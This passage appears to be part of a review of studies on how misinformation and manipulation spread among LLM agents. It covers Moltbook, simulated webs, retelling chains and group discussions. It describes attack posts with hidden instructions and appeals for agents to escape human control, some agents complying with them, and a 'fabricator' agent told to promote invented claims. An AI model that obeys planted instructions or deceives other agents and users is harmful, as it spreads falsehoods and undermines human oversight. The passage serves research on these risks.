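Feng and colleagues found that most comments openly attacking another agent got no reply, and that most of the replies were neutral. They conclude that agents tend to disengage from hostility. But Li cites an earlier analysis in which over 93% of all comments on Moltbook got no reply. To show that agents avoid hostility in particular, researchers would have to compare reply rates for hostile and friendly comments.

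When a thread opened with a hostile post, the proportion of hostile comments rose from 3.6% to 13.7%. Some subjects may provoke more hostility, but we would not expect this increase if agents reliably disengaged from hostile threads. Feng and colleagues did find much less hostility in Moltbook's comments than in Reddit's.

None of this measures resharing. Ten agents that ask for the evidence behind the lead post might add as many comments to it as ten agents that believe it.

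### Do manipulative posts really get six times the engagement?

Zhang and colleagues searched nine days of Moltbook activity for patterns that suggest an attack, such as hidden instructions or appeals to agents to free themselves from human control. Posts with these patterns had an average vote score of 309.3, about six times the 51.3 average for other posts, but they got only 2.1 times as many comments.

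Much of the difference in votes comes from the four highest-scoring posts on the platform, all of them attack posts, with a combined score of about 2.77 million. The detector flagged 15,915 items, including comments. Even if all of them were posts, the total score of attack posts would be about 4.92 million, so those four supplied at least 56% of it. Without them, the average score of attack posts falls to 136 at most. If fewer than about 10,700 of the flagged items were posts, the remaining attack posts scored lower on average than ordinary ones.

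The votes may not be genuine. The top post scored 730,718, but the dataset contains only 27,269 agents. The score is possible because Moltbook claimed many more registered agents. However, another popular post described a flaw in the voting system and included working code to exploit it.

About 17% of replies discussed the attack as an interesting philosophical question, 7.5% warned about it or reported it, and 4.9% complied. Engaging with a manipulative post therefore usually did not mean obeying it. The detector relied on patterns in the text, so it did not assess whether a post's factual claims were true.

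### What happens to doubt when agents retell a story

Passing on a story often means summarising it, and the summary may leave out expressions of doubt. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) found that a language model retelling stories tended to keep negative, social and threatening details, as people do. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, built on such work with much longer chains. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model, repeating this 100 times. These chains had no personas that could distort the story, unlike those in Maurya and colleagues' experiment.

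In one text, a 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries, Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details, of which about 9 survived on average. The city's name survived in every chain of retellings. Hedges, such as a councilman's warning that costs were "likely to increase", had a half-life of one retelling. At that rate, only about 3% would survive five.

Losing a hedge matters most when the claim it qualifies remains. If a parent in Millbrook writes that the water "may contain lead", a retelling that drops only "may" creates a false certainty. Dropping the whole sentence does no harm. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that hedges were often lost while their claims remained. But the claims they tracked disappeared as fast as the hedges did, so the library article is weak evidence for this.

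The second experiment tested certainty directly. The researchers wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely certain, and scored each from 0 to 10 for assertiveness. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 retellings they had all moved to around 4.4. The hesitant ones gained up to 1.8 points, and the overconfident ones lost up to 2.6.

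The model added doubt to overconfident texts and removed it from hesitant ones. A rumour that states the lead as a fact might end up sounding more careful, but a parent's uncertainty would end up sounding more like established knowledge. In both cases, readers would lose a clue to how good the evidence was. The chains also muted emotion, especially morally charged negative emotion, whereas Acerbi and Stubbersfield found a preference for negative details. People who read the final versions rated them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

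These results come from one model and one instruction, and asking for the important parts could lead the model to cut qualifications. Like Maurya and colleagues' chains, the results also show how text changes when it is rewritten, not which text gets reshared.

### One fabricator and a simulated web

Yu and colleagues named their experiment after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. They wrote 540 false claims about things that don't exist, such as a fitness tracker called the Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan or a seventh member of the pop group IVE. The networks were much smaller than those in OASIS. Most had one "fabricator" that was told to promote the claim and five "honest" agents that weren't told to favour either side.

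The agents shared a simulated web that at first held only real pages on related topics, none of which mentioned the invented thing. The fabricator then published an article supporting the claim. In each of ten rounds, the honest agents searched this web, read the top three results and messages from neighbouring agents, and then accepted the claim, rejected it or said they were uncertain. They also kept private notes. Whenever an honest agent accepted the claim, the software had it write a supporting article, which the others could find in later searches.

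The table gives averages across three network layouts, with every agent in a network running on the same model.

| Model | Accepted when asked with no other information | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

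The numbers in the first column are low partly because Yu and colleagues had dropped any claim that a small model accepted without support. But every model accepted far more claims after reading what the fabricator and the other agents had written.

In the test with nine honest agents, which used only Qwen3-8B, one fabricator got an average of 83.4% of them, or between seven and eight, to accept its fabrication.

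A claim's plausibility affected whether agents accepted it less than its subject did. Across four Qwen models, agents accepted 97.8% of ordinary claims, such as a pop group adding a member, but still accepted 82.4% of impossible ones, which broke a law of physics, a mathematical definition or a similar hard rule. By subject, they accepted 98.1% of claims about commerce and 72.4% of those about mathematics.

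The Rowan tracker example shows how a careful agent can come to accept a fabricated claim. In the first round, a GPT-5.5 agent noticed that only one source mentioned the product and that the others described different Xiaomi bands, so it answered "uncertain". In the second round, a neighbour said it had accepted the claim, and the agent's search returned three articles about the Rowan. The fabricator had written one of them, and agents that had already accepted the claim had written the other two. The agent then accepted the claim too, although all three articles traced back to the same fabrication.

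Agents accepted far more claims from web search than from conversation. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B agents with only web access accepted 85.0% of claims, almost the same as with every channel open, while agents with only conversation accepted 27.5%. In another test, an agent that saw ten search results at once accepted 88.1% of claims when just one of the results was a fabricated article.

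The quality of the fabrication probably matters for stronger models, which may reject clumsy misinformation but accept a version written by an equally capable model. Claude Opus 5 agents in a fully connected network accepted 47.2% of claims when the fabricator also ran on Opus 5. They accepted 10.0% when it ran on Qwen3-8B, though this test used only 100 of the claims.

### Accepting a claim and passing it on

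The software required honest agents to publish a supporting article whenever they accepted a claim. When Yu and colleagues stopped honest agents from publishing, acceptance hardly changed, falling from 84.4% to 83.1%. The experiment therefore mostly measures belief, or at least stated belief.

A follow-up test came closer to voluntary sharing. After the ten rounds, the researchers asked each honest agent for three recommendations, such as fitness trackers to buy, without mentioning the invented product. The agents answered using only what they had already read. Qwen3-32B included the invented product in 75.8% of its answers, GPT-5.5 in 35.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 15.6%. Agents that recommended it usually put it first. Something similar happened outside the laboratory in 2026, when several AI assistants recommended a wristband that didn't exist after paid services had posted many articles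 online promoting it.

When the fabricator stopped after a few rounds, acceptance of the claim in two small models changed by less than a percentage point. Specific corrections lowered acceptance much more than general advice to be careful. Reminding Qwen3-8B agents from the start to judge independently lowered it only from 84.4% to 79.7%. Adding an article that refuted the claim lowered it to 57.1%, and sending every agent a correction lowered it to 27.8%.

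### Colleagues who are misinformed

False information can also spread when no agent is trying to deceive. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three agents discuss a question and agree on an answer. Before the discussion, some of them read a passage that supported a wrong answer, with no warning that it might be false. The researchers used three open models and questions on common sense, general knowledge and morality.

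When an agent working alone read a relevant false passage, its accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages, whether true or false, usually lowered accuracy by at most 6 points. The agents were therefore using the false passage as information about the question, not just losing track because they had more to read.

When one of three agents was misinformed, discussion did no better than a majority vote among agents that never spoke to one another, and on moral questions it did 7 to 12 points worse. Two well-informed agents would outvote a misinformed one, but in a discussion the misinformed agent could persuade them. When most of the group was misinformed, discussion raised accuracy by up to 24 points over the majority vote.

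The misinformed agent changed other agents' answers more often mainly because it disagreed with them more often. When agents disagreed with it, they switched to its answer no more often than they switched to any other dissenting agent's.

Correct information sometimes influenced the group more than misinformation did. On the common-sense questions, giving a true passage to one of the three agents produced 48 to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three, while misinforming one agent did only 25 to 28% of the damage of misinforming all three. The gap was smaller on general-knowledge questions, and one model showed no gap on them.

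In Becker and colleagues' study, a one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when the group decided by vote. This warning may have helped more than the reminder in Yu and colleagues' experiment did because Becker's agents often knew enough to answer correctly without the passage, whereas Yu's agents were reading about an invented fitness tracker and had no other knowledge of it.

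### How many colleagues does it take?

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, tested two small models (3 and 7 billion parameters) on claims that no agent could check, such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston." They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim and that the rest had not given a view. The agent then had to adopt or decline the claim. They measured how many accepting peers it took to bring the probability of adopting to 50%.

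Agents adopted a plausible claim after three peers had if the prompt described those peers as experts, and after about nine if it described them as unreliable. Less plausible claims took more peers. An agent's persona could override these thresholds. A credulous agent adopted even an implausible claim after one peer had, while a hardened sceptic never adopted any claim.

Endorsements from nine unreliable peers should count for little if all nine heard the claim from the same person, and the prompt didn't include where they heard it. An agent that counts endorsements can therefore mistake repetition for independent evidence, as the GPT-5.5 agent did when it found three articles with one origin.

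Banerjee and Moghaddas then put 30 agents in a network and let the claim spread. They fixed a growing number of agents as believers, then removed that pressure. Once the whole group had accepted the claim, it kept believing after the pressure was gone. The gap between the pressure needed to establish the belief and the pressure needed to maintain it was larger for implausible claims. Together with Yu and colleagues' test of stopping the fabricator, this suggests that agents' caution matters most before others have accepted a claim.

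### Evidence from a colleague and content in a feed

These experiments are consistent with the low sharing of false news in MOSAIC. Agents may treat a colleague's message or a search result as evidence about the world, but judge a post in a feed as content to share or ignore. None of these studies compared the two situations directly, so this is an inference.

The best support comes from Yu and colleagues' Qwen3-8B agents, which accepted 4.1% of claims presented alone and 88.1% when one of ten search results was an article supporting the claim. The article came from an agent instructed to promote the claim and provided no independent confirmation. The agents seem to have trusted it because it appeared in the search results. The prompt probably contributed, since it told agents to consider the sources "when forming your judgment". MOSAIC's prompt, by contrast, asked agents what they wanted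 to do with their feed.

An agent could behave in both ways without changing its threshold for sharing. If a search result made it more confident in a claim, it would be more likely to share that claim.

Other explanations are possible. Many of MOSAIC's false posts may have been hoaxes already debunked in the models' training data, whereas nobody had written about the Rowan tracker. Yu and colleagues' agents also considered one claim for ten rounds, while an agent in MOSAIC had a whole feed to consider. To separate these explanations, researchers could present the same unfamiliar claim as a post, a colleague's message or a search result, and ask each agent how confident it is in the claim and whether it would share it.

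The distinction may not last long in practice, because a post from an agent's feed can also appear in its search results. On Monday, an agent might see the post about lead in the school's water and ignore it. If a parent asks on Tuesday whether the water is safe and the agent's search tool returns the same post, the agent might tell the parent that tests have found lead.
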